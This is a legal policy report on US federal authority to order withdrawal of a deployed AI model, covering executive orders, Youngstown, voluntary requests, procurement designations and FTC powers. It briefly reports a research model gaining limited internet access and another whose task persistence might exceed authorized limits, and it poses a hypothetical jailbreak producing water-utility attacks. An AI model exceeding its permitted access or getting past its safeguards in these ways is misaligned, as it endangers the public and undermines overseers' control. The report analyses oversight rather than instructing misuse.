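# US federal authority to order an American developer to withdraw a deployed AI model

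## What a withdrawal order is and what makes one lawful

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind the best-known chatbots, can do many kinds of task, from drafting letters to writing software, and its developer does not sell it for any single regulated use. Congress has given federal agencies power to recall cars, food and toys, but no US statute plainly lets a federal official order an American company to stop serving a general-purpose model to the American public. Lawyers disagree about whether some older power, written for another purpose, would authorize such an order.

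The disagreement was mostly theoretical until 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export-control law to order the developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company took both offline for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

### What counts as a withdrawal order

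A withdrawal order is a legally binding government order that requires a developer to stop making a deployed model available, wholly or partly, temporarily or permanently. A request does not qualify, however much pressure the government applies. The model must already be in use, so that people lose something when it is withdrawn.

A withdrawal order is most likely to work against a hosted model, which runs on the developer's or a cloud company's servers and is available to users over the internet. Whoever controls the servers can cut off access. An order is less likely to work against an open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

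Several other government measures resemble a withdrawal order but need different legal powers. One is blocking a release. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June 2026 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. This delayed the public's access to a new model without removing one already in use. Another measure is an order to fix a model, which leaves it in service while the developer repairs a safeguard. Officials may offer a developer the choice of fixing a model or withdrawing it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) relays a claim by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, that the administration first asked Anthropic to fix a vulnerability or pull the model.

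Restrictions on users are harder to separate from withdrawal. An order that bars the general public but leaves a few vetted customers is a partial withdrawal, while one that bars only a defined group is a user restriction. A user restriction becomes a withdrawal in practice when the developer cannot tell the barred users from everyone else. Rozenshtein explains the June shutdown this way, saying that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality.

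The government can also stop using a model, as any customer can. The Defense Department went further in February 2026 and designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over contract terms. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) recounts the dispute and a federal judge's finding that the designation was unconstitutional. Even a lawful decision to end federal use would have left the model available to the public.

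### The running case

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A US company serves a hosted general-purpose model to 200 million people, most of them American. On a Friday, federal officials receive evidence of a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. The jailbreak makes the model produce working attacks on water utilities. Nobody has been harmed yet. The company disputes the evidence and keeps serving the model.

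These facts resemble those of June 2026, but two differences make the officials' position worse. Unlike Anthropic, this company refuses to obey. The officials here also want to cut off American users, not just foreign ones, because an attacker could as easily be in the United States as abroad.

Whether a particular legal power is any use to them depends on seven questions:

1. Who may issue the order?
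2. What must that person or body find first?
3. Does the power cover a general-purpose model?
4. Does it reach American users?
5. How fast does it work?
6. What does defiance cost the company?
7. How can the developer contest the order?

### Why the President's signature is not enough

The quickest approach would be for the President to sign an executive order, a written directive, telling the company to withdraw the model. Presidents have issued executive orders since George Washington, and their power to do so is widely accepted, although no statute grants it in general terms. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a report for Congress's research service, explains that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the President's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated.

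Most executive orders give instructions to officials. The AI order that President Trump signed in December 2025, for example, told the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order did not override any state law and could not have done so. In the running case, an order of this type could instruct the Secretary of Commerce to use every lawful means against the model, but it would give the Secretary no new powers.

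An executive order can bind private companies when a statute authorises it. In April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply, and directed the Secretary of Agriculture to ensure that meat and poultry processors kept operating. Richards uses the episode to show how delegation works. The order had legal force over the meat industry only because Congress had authorised the President to set priorities among contracts and allocate materials, subject to certain findings. The President made those findings in the order.

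So the officials need either an act of Congress or a power that the Constitution gives the President directly. The leading case on the second is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

### The steel seizure

During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union was in dispute with the steel companies and called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April 1952. President Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger national defence, so a few hours before the deadline he ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The Secretary told the company presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. They obeyed under protest and sued.

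Two statutes allowed the President to seize property under certain conditions. The government admitted that it had not met those conditions, and it dismissed one statute's procedure as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. It relied instead on "inherent power", which it inferred from the President's constitutional duties taken together.

The Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, held that the President's authority had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and found it in neither. The President's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed did not authorize the order, because Truman was setting his own policy rather than carrying out a law. His role as Commander in Chief did not allow him to take private property to keep a labour dispute from halting production. Black also noted that in 1947 Congress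 had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in such emergencies.

Later courts have made more use of a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result but thought that presidential power rises and falls with the position Congress has taken. Jackson sorted cases into three categories:

- Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication. The President then has all his own power plus all that Congress can delegate, and a challenger faces a heavy burden.
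- Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The President must rely on his own authority in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on theory.
- The act goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Presidential power is then at its "lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the act only by holding that Congress has no say in the matter.

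Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had passed three sets of rules for taking over property and Truman had used none of them. Jackson acknowledged that the categories are rough. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court described them as points along a spectrum.

### A presidential order against a model

Truman seized steel mills to keep them operating, whereas the order in the running case would make a company stop offering a service, and officials would not take possession of anything. Justice William Douglas's reasoning in *Youngstown* therefore applies less strongly here, because he argued that a seizure obliges the government to pay compensation and that only Congress can raise the money. Black's reasoning still applies, because an order forbidding a company to offer a lawful service is a rule of conduct for private business, and he left the making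 of such rules to Congress.

Government lawyers would try hardest to show that an existing statute authorised the order, but the statute has to contain that power. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law on economic measures in national emergencies, does not let the President impose tariffs, even after declaring an emergency. It therefore upheld a ruling against two sets of tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026).

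If no statute authorizes the order, the government's fallback is to argue that Congress's silence permits it. In *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to set aside public land without statutory authority, largely because Congress had let at least 252 such orders stand. Presidents have no comparable record of ordering AI models withdrawn. Even the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter cited the export-control statute and regulations rather than inherent power, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026).

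The developer would reply that Congress has written recall powers for some products, licensing rules for exports and emergency statutes with their own conditions, and chose to leave general-purpose models at home out of all of them. An order that fills that gap would then go against the will of Congress. This question would probably decide a real case, and *Youngstown* does not settle it, because the 1952 Court could point to an amendment that Congress had rejected. For AI there is so far only a pending bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, as DW reported in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). A bill that Congress has not yet voted on is weak evidence of what Congress wants. If Congress voted it down, the developer's argument would be much stronger.

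The President could also argue from the danger to water supplies, and two of the six justices in the majority left room for that argument. Justice Harold Burton said that the steel dispute was not comparable to an imminent invasion or a threatened attack, and did not decide what a President might do about one. Justice Tom Clark wrote that the Constitution gives the President extensive authority in a grave national emergency, so long as Congress has not prescribed another procedure. A working method for attacking water utilities is closer to a threatened attack than a strike was. But in the running case, no attack is under way, the company contests the evidence, and the order would apply to an American business instead of the attackers. Jackson was willing to read the Commander in Chief's powers generously when a President used them "against the outside world", but much less so when he used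 them at home.

Jackson also distrusted the argument that an emergency itself gives the President power. He suspected that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", and he saw little need for unwritten ones when Congress could pass statutes granting powers that take effect only when a President invokes them. In 1939 the Attorney General counted ninety-nine such grants.

Judged by the seven questions, a bare presidential order looks fairly strong on paper but is hard to enforce if the developer refuses to comply. Only the President has to sign it. With no statute, there is no required finding and no list of covered products, so the order can name any model, cut off every American user, and be issued on the Friday night. But Truman's order contained no penalty for refusal, and penalties on private companies generally need a statute. To contest the order, the developer would sue the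 officials who tried to enforce it, which is the usual way to get a presidential directive before a court.

The timing of the steel case is somewhat encouraging for the officials. Truman signed the seizure order on 8 April. A district court blocked the seizure on 30 April, an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day, and the Supreme Court decided the case on 2 June. The unlawful order had lasted nearly eight weeks, which might be long enough to repair a model's safeguards. But it lasted because the steel companies obeyed while they sued, and the company in the running case has already refused.

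### What existing statutes seemed to offer in 2024

That leaves existing statutes. The broadest survey of them is *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memorandum by Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues that the Institute for Law & AI published in July 2024. Bullock and colleagues examined whether the government could use existing law to run a full system of oversight for frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. The system would track and license the hardware for making these models, track and license their creation, and license their distribution.

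Their short answer was "no", and they wrote that a robust regime "would almost certainly require new legislation". They still reviewed the existing powers, deliberately including doubtful ones, and listed them in descending order of likely usefulness. The Defense Production Act and the export regulations came near the top, and laws on chemical and biological weapons near the bottom. They declined to estimate how any of these powers would hold up in court, because too much would depend on the details of each order.

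They asked a broader question than the one in the running case. A licensing system has to cover every developer, year after year, whereas the officials here want one model withdrawn, perhaps for a few weeks. A statute could be far too narrow to support licensing and still be enough to authorize that withdrawal. So the finding is strong evidence that Congress has not built a general system for controlling models, but weaker evidence that no official could force a withdrawal.

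In April 2026, two of the memorandum's contributors argued in *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) that governments should prepare flexible legal powers before they need them, because designing such powers takes years and the time for a proportionate response may pass before the danger is unmistakable. The 2024 finding was a judgement about law that nobody had yet tried to use in this way, and the export-control order of June 2026 has since tested that judgement.

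## Asking the developer to withdraw the model voluntarily

The officials in the running case can begin by calling the company on Friday afternoon. They need no statute, because a request does not legally oblige the company to act. They can ask for anything a withdrawal order might contain, such as taking the model offline, restricting it to vetted customers, or suspending it until engineers have blocked the jailbreak. The company may agree, refuse, or offer a more limited step.

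The law restricts what officials may threaten. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to stop doing business with a gun-rights group. The Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them in order to suppress views the government dislikes. A developer could rely on that ruling if officials threatened it with unrelated penalties over its model's output. It would help less in the running case, where officials object to working attack code rather than an opinion.

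In 2026 the Trump administration made its requests to AI developers more formal through an executive order in June, a framework that officials wrote under that order, and an accord that six companies signed in September.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. Under the official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), agencies first develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Agencies then design a voluntary framework in which developers can ask the government whether a model "under development" qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing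 the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days are therefore counted back from this limited early release, which may come well before the public launch.

No official approves or blocks anything in this process. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement by himself because the order invokes no statute that would support one, and courts would quickly have stopped any attempt. The same limit on presidential power applied in the steel seizure case.

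The order's review process covers only models not yet released to the public, and the order has no provision for withdrawing one after release. For models already in use, it aims to widen access by directing officials to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

Older arrangements came closer to covering deployed models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". Under such agreements, government testers could examine a model that the public was already using, but could not require the company to act on what they found.

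Section 3(c) also protects developers less than it might appear to. It limits how officials may read one section of the order, while section 5 leaves all of agencies' existing legal powers intact. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue the government for breaking the order's assurance about licensing. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers, export control, against Anthropic.

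### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the framework. They reportedly finished it early that month and declined to publish it, according to an article by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress. In October, Conner reported in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

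Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and argues in the earlier article that several steps together created it, though no single one did. The administration now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who may use them early and when the public may have them. He argues that companies go along with this because they saw what happened to Anthropic in June, so the export-control order acts as an implicit threat to every other developer. Tech Policy Press similarly describes a process that ran for its first eight weeks without published criteria or defined timelines, based only on government pressure and the companies' likely calculation that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

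The licensing label fits the practical effect better than the legal position. Under a true licensing law, a company that launches without a licence commits an offence, and the regulator can usually revoke a licence. Neither feature is visible here. OpenAI would have angered the administration by ignoring its request in June, but nobody has identified a law that it would have broken. The lack of a power to revoke matters more for withdrawal, because revoking a licence is how a regulator normally takes a product off the market. Given the secrecy around the framework, a provision on deployed models can't be ruled out. But Trump told officials to write a framework for models under development, so such a provision would go beyond his order, and a company could ignore it without breaking any law.

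### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite the title, it concerns AI in general, for which "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. The document is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish:

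1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
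4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

Unlike the executive order's review process, the accord covers deployed models. If a signatory's own monitoring showed that a model in public use was producing working attacks on water utilities, the board committee would be expected to make sure the company fixed the problem. The company would still choose the remedy, and might add a new filter instead of withdrawing the model. None of the four layers names withdrawal as a remedy or gives a federal official a role in choosing one.

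Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). It is not legally binding, and it created no new regulatory requirements. Trump also proposed a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", and said he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. Such a committee could embarrass a company that kept a dangerous model in service, but it could not force the company to withdraw the model unless Congress gave the committee that power. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

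Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This objection is especially serious for withdrawal, because a company that sets its own threshold for a dangerous model can decide that its most profitable model falls below it. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already taking some of these measures, or had promised to, so the accord may have changed their behaviour less than it appeared to.

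### What companies have agreed to hold back

Between June and November 2026, companies held back models or paused work on them several times. The government initiated only one of the episodes below, and none involved withdrawing a model that the public was already using.

| Date (2026) | What the company did | Who initiated it | What it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners | The government | A new release |
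| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | OpenAI | Training |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | OpenAI | Training and research |
| 28 September | OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | A future release |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a pause in general release of new frontier models | Anthropic | Future releases |

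The GPT-5.6 launch is the clearest evidence that a request can work. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June. After it showed the government its plans, officials asked it to start with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with them, and it complied. RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change as "bad news", and that the company said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

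OpenAI openly disliked the request but accepted it and kept to it for nearly two weeks. However, it gave up less than it would have by withdrawing a deployed model, because nobody had yet built a business or a daily habit around GPT-5.6 and the company could expect to launch it soon. The request also came two weeks after the order against Anthropic, so OpenAI had good reason to wonder what would follow a refusal. The Center for American Progress treats that order as the real reason OpenAI cooperated. It may well be right, though OpenAI described the limited launch as part of its continuing work with the government. If it is right, the episode is poor evidence of what a request can achieve without a threat behind it.

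OpenAI's later pauses were its own decisions. In August, the company announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). During that pause, the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished but unreleased model. OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns, and its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI was not satisfied that this persistence would stay within authorized limits. The delay came a day before the White House meeting and amid growing political pressure, but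 Beaumont mentions no official who asked for it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the November pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company stopped general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse, but customers kept access to the models they already had. It also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay.

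These pauses show that developers will sometimes delay a model for safety without being ordered to. They are weaker evidence that developers would withdraw one, because withdrawal cuts off people who already pay for the model and rely on it, whereas delay gives up revenue not yet earned. The only reported request to pull a deployed model is the one that David Sacks says the administration made to Anthropic before the June order, and the facts of that exchange are disputed.

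Informal requests from Congress have been no more successful. Senator Chris Van Hollen wrote on 29 September that he had called on OpenAI to reconsider its release of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the delayed model, and was still waiting for answers to key questions. His post appears in a discussion on the Drudge Retort, a news aggregator, under *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter 2026). Neither a single senator nor an executive official without statutory authority can order a company to comply.

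### The government as a customer

Officials can also pressure a developer by refusing to buy from it. The February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how far such pressure can go, although the Pentagon wanted broader rights to use Anthropic's models, not the withdrawal of one. Anthropic insisted on keeping its limits on their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

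When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Congress wrote the procurement laws behind such designations to keep adversaries from sabotaging or subverting sensitive government systems through suppliers. Officials who find such a risk can exclude a supplier from certain government contracts and require other contractors to exclude it from their work on those contracts. The second power makes a designation more damaging than a lost sale, because defence contractors may find it simpler to stop using the supplier's products altogether.

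Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. A federal court in California ruled against the designation in August 2026, but in September a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the Pentagon. Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The two rulings could both stand because the Pentagon had acted under two procurement statutes, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to go straight to the D.C. Circuit. An official who wanted to designate another developer would therefore have one recent ruling in support and one against.

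Even if the Pentagon won completely, it could not order a developer to withdraw a model, because procurement law governs only what the government and its contractors buy. More than three months after the designation, Anthropic was still serving its models to the public, and the Commerce Department had to use a different body of law to interrupt that service.

The threat of exclusion may still persuade a company that depends on federal contracts. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon the day after the government acted against Anthropic, and would have noted the possible consequences of a failed negotiation. But the government also needs the suppliers it might exclude. The Congressional Research Service reports that three days after signing the June executive order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work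 with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". An agency that depends on a model will hesitate to punish its developer. For a company with 200 million users, most of them private individuals, losing federal contracts might also cost less than closing the service for a week.

### Whether voluntary action is enough

Speed is the best reason to start with a request. A company that agrees can restrict a hosted model as soon as its engineers act, while an official who needs a legal order has to find a statute, document the facts and prepare for a lawsuit. On 26 June the government got a launch changed without taking any of these steps.

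Developers also know more about their models than officials do. In September, OpenAI's own researchers judged from tests that GPT-6.1 Astra, which the public had not used, was not ready. A developer that takes a warning seriously can check whether a jailbreak works, which versions it affects and whether a narrower fix would be enough. An official who orders a withdrawal without that knowledge may withdraw too much or leave the dangerous part in service.

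Some people also fear that a president would abuse a formal power. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party, but not the other, early access to a new model, or that delays one company's release while approving that of a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The argument is that a company can refuse an improper request if officials can only ask.

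This last argument is weak because the Center offers those examples as dangers of the present system, in which officials nominally only make requests. A legal order must state its legal authority, and the company can challenge it in court. A private request backed by hints about contracts or export controls may achieve the same result while leaving the company little to challenge. If the government does not publish the standard it applies, competitors and the public cannot tell whether it has treated two companies alike.

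The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary structure leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. It says they might decline because participation exposes a company to probing questions about its model's design, training data and safety test results, and because the information collected could attract attackers. Voluntary schemes may therefore be least effective for developers with weak safeguards, which have the most to hide from such a review.

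Competition makes voluntary withdrawal harder even for a company with good intentions. Users who lose one chatbot can open another within minutes, and some will not come back. Each developer may be willing to withdraw a dangerous model if its rivals do the same, but have no way to bind them. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that drive unsafe decisions. The accord provides for the companies to meet regularly and agree on standards, which might reduce the pressure over time, but these meetings do not compensate a company that goes offline alone.

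The evidence supports asking the developer to withdraw the model before trying to compel it, but not relying on the developer to agree. Developers have made real concessions so far, but only on models the public did not yet have. Supporters of mandatory testing similarly argue that the government should not rely on voluntary cooperation when models are released, and several bills in Congress would make testing a legal requirement.

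### The request in the running case

On Friday evening, the officials call the company and ask it to withdraw the model. Anyone in government may make this request without a formal finding, and it can cover any model and all its users, including Americans. A request therefore appears even more flexible than a presidential order, but it is weak here because the company has already disputed the evidence and refused.

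The officials could try to settle the factual dispute before asking again. They could show the company's security staff how the jailbreak works and propose a joint test over the weekend with NIST's experts present. If the company already has an agreement giving NIST access to released models, the test would need no new negotiation. If the jailbreak works in front of the company's own engineers, its managers would find it harder to call the evidence unreliable. If the company signed the September accord, officials could also take the result to the board committee responsible for making sure problems are fixed.

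A developer that refuses to withdraw the model might still agree to restrict it. It could block questions about industrial control systems, suspend new accounts, or limit the riskiest functions to customers whose identity it has checked. Each of these measures would keep most of the service running but leave some of the danger, because an attacker who had found one way past the safeguards might find another.

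Meanwhile, the officials can warn the water utilities and help them repair their systems, which requires nothing from the developer. The June executive order directs agencies to set up a clearinghouse, in voluntary cooperation with industry, to find software vulnerabilities and distribute repairs. It also tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But many utilities are small, repairs take time, and a prosecution usually begins after the damage is done.

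If the company still refuses on Monday, its refusal breaks no law. The officials can cancel its federal contracts, but 200 million people will still be able to use the model. To do more, the officials need a statute that penalizes refusal, or evidence that the company has already broken another law, for instance by misleading its customers about the model's safety.

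## Using the Federal Trade Commission against a deployed model

A company that misleads its customers about a model's safety may break Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces Section 5. It has up to five commissioners, who decide by majority vote. Section 5 covers most businesses and is not limited to particular products, so it applies to general-purpose models. It also protects American consumers, whom the officials in the running case most want to reach.

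In 2024, Bullock and colleagues counted the FTC among the more promising existing authorities. They also cited other commentators' warning that Section 5 would be an "awkward tool" against dangers such as weapons development, which the agency has not traditionally handled.

### What counts as unfair or deceptive

Congress wrote the test for unfairness into Section 5(n) of the Act in 1994. The FTC can treat a practice as unfair only if all three of these conditions hold:

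1. The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The FTC may also consider public policy, but Section 5(n) does not allow policy to be the main ground for its decision. Commissioners who believe that a model threatens national security must therefore still show that it injures consumers.

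Deception requires a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose. The FTC does not have to prove injury or weigh the product's benefits.

Most of the FTC's AI cases have involved deception. In a comment on an FTC proposal, written for the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) lists four of them: DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer"; IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software; Evolv, which sold weapons scanners; and Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text. All four companies settled and could keep selling their products once they stopped making claims they could not support. The Evolv case is the most relevant to a dangerous model. The FTC alleged that the company had exaggerated how well its scanners found weapons in schools. The settlement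 let some schools cancel their contracts, but the scanners stayed on the market.

### How the FTC gets an order

The FTC has two ways to stop a practice. The first is a case inside the agency:

1. The commissioners vote to issue a complaint. They need "reason to believe" that the company is breaking the law, and must think that a case would serve the public interest.
2. An administrative law judge, who works at the FTC, hears evidence from both sides. The hearing date must be at least 30 days after the company receives the complaint.
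3. The judge issues a decision, and the case goes to the commissioners. If they find a violation, they issue an order to cease and desist, which tells the company to stop the practice.
4. The company has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to set the order aside. If it does so, the order normally takes effect on the sixtieth day anyway, unless the FTC or the court suspends it.

Even if the hearing and the decision took no time, the two waiting periods would total about three months. Real cases take much longer. The FTC issued a complaint against Intuit in March 2022 over advertisements for "free" tax software. The administrative judge ruled in September 2023, and the commissioners issued their order in January 2024, 22 months after the complaint. Intuit then took the case to a federal appeals court. In an earlier case, against the medical laboratory LabMD, the FTC took almost three years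 to issue an order, and an appeals court threw it out almost two years later.

A company normally pays no fine for a first violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act. Once an FTC order is final, each violation of it can cost up to $53,088 at the 2025 rate, and each day of a continuing failure to obey counts as a separate violation. A week of defiance could therefore cost a developer up to about $372,000. The total would become very large only if a court agreed to count each user or each sale as a violation.

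The second way is a lawsuit under Section 13(b) of the Act, the only one fast enough for the running case. If the FTC has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, it can ask a federal district court for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the conduct while the agency's own case continues. Once the commissioners decide to sue, an independent judge decides whether to grant the order, considering how likely the FTC is to win and the harm on each side. If the FTC has not yet issued its administrative complaint, it must do so within a period the judge sets, at most 20 days, or the injunction lapses.

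The purpose of Section 13(b) suits an order to take a model offline. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the section does not allow the FTC to recover money for consumers, because it is about stopping present and future conduct. Many courts have let the FTC win without showing irreparable harm, which private plaintiffs must show. But in *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held the federal labor board to the ordinary, stricter test under a different statute, and a developer would argue that the FTC should have to meet that test too.

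The Intuit case also shows that a request for an injunction under Section 13(b) can be decided quickly and still fail. The FTC went to court on 28 March 2022, and the judge refused the injunction on 22 April. By then the tax filing deadline had passed and Intuit had withdrawn its most plainly deceptive advertisements, so the judge saw little left to stop. In cases of outright fraud, judges have issued temporary restraining orders, which apply for a short period before a fuller hearing, within days.

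### Orders to delete models

The FTC has already made companies destroy AI models, and at first sight these orders look like the precedent that the officials need.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete | Did it consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Its photo app misled users about facial recognition, which was on by default for most of them, and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts | Those photos, face data taken without consent, and the models and algorithms developed from users' photos and videos | Yes |
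| WW International, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Its Kurbo weight-loss app collected data from children under 13 without proper parental permission, in breach of a children's privacy law | The data and any algorithms derived from it; the company also paid $1.5 million | Yes |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Its facial recognition system wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves, and the company had no reasonable safeguards against this | The images and any algorithms developed from them; the company also accepted a five-year ban on facial recognition for surveillance | Yes |

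In the Everalbum and WW cases, the companies had built something valuable from data they had no right to use. Deletion took away the proceeds, much as a court might order a thief to hand over whatever he bought with stolen money. The algorithms had to be deleted whether or not they were dangerous. The developer in the running case may have trained its model entirely on lawful data. It would then have no such proceeds to give up, even though the model would be just as useful to an attacker.

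The Rite Aid case is a closer precedent because the FTC objected to what the system did to people in the company's shops. But the system had already injured people over several years, and the ban applied to one pharmacy chain's use of a flawed camera system, not to a supplier's provision of a general-purpose model.

All three precedents are weaker because the companies consented. By settling, they gave up the chance to argue that the FTC lacks the power to order deletion, so no court had to decide whether Section 5 allows it over a company's objection. The FTC did impose a similar order without a settlement in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. But that company was bankrupt and did not contest the case, whereas a developer with 200 million users would contest such an order vigorously.

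### The FTC's position on AI in 2025 and 2026

An FTC order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant, came closer to a withdrawal than any of the deletion orders. In September 2024, the FTC accused the company of giving users the means to deceive shoppers through a feature that wrote customer reviews. The case was one of five AI cases in Operation AI Comply. The consent order banned Rytr from providing the review service but allowed it to keep selling the rest of its assistant.

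Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. He argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial and unavoidable injury, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Ferguson thought that penalizing a developer because third parties could misuse a multipurpose tool would stretch the agency's authority and discourage innovation.

Ferguson later became chairman. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December the FTC set the Rytr order aside, the first time it had acted on that instruction, according to Inside Privacy. Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were then the only sitting commissioners, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). They concluded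 that the facts in the 2024 complaint did not amount to a Section 5 violation, and that the order burdened innovation without benefiting consumers. They wrote that condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner" was inconsistent with the law, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025).

Lawyers who advise technology companies expected the decision to limit future cases. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* predicted that the FTC would want evidence of consumer harm before it used its unfairness power against products with both lawful and unlawful uses. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) read the decision as ruling out cases that rest mainly on speculative misuse by others. The running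 case would be hard to bring within those limits. If the evidence is sound, the jailbreak is more than speculation, but any injury still depends on a third party deciding to attack.

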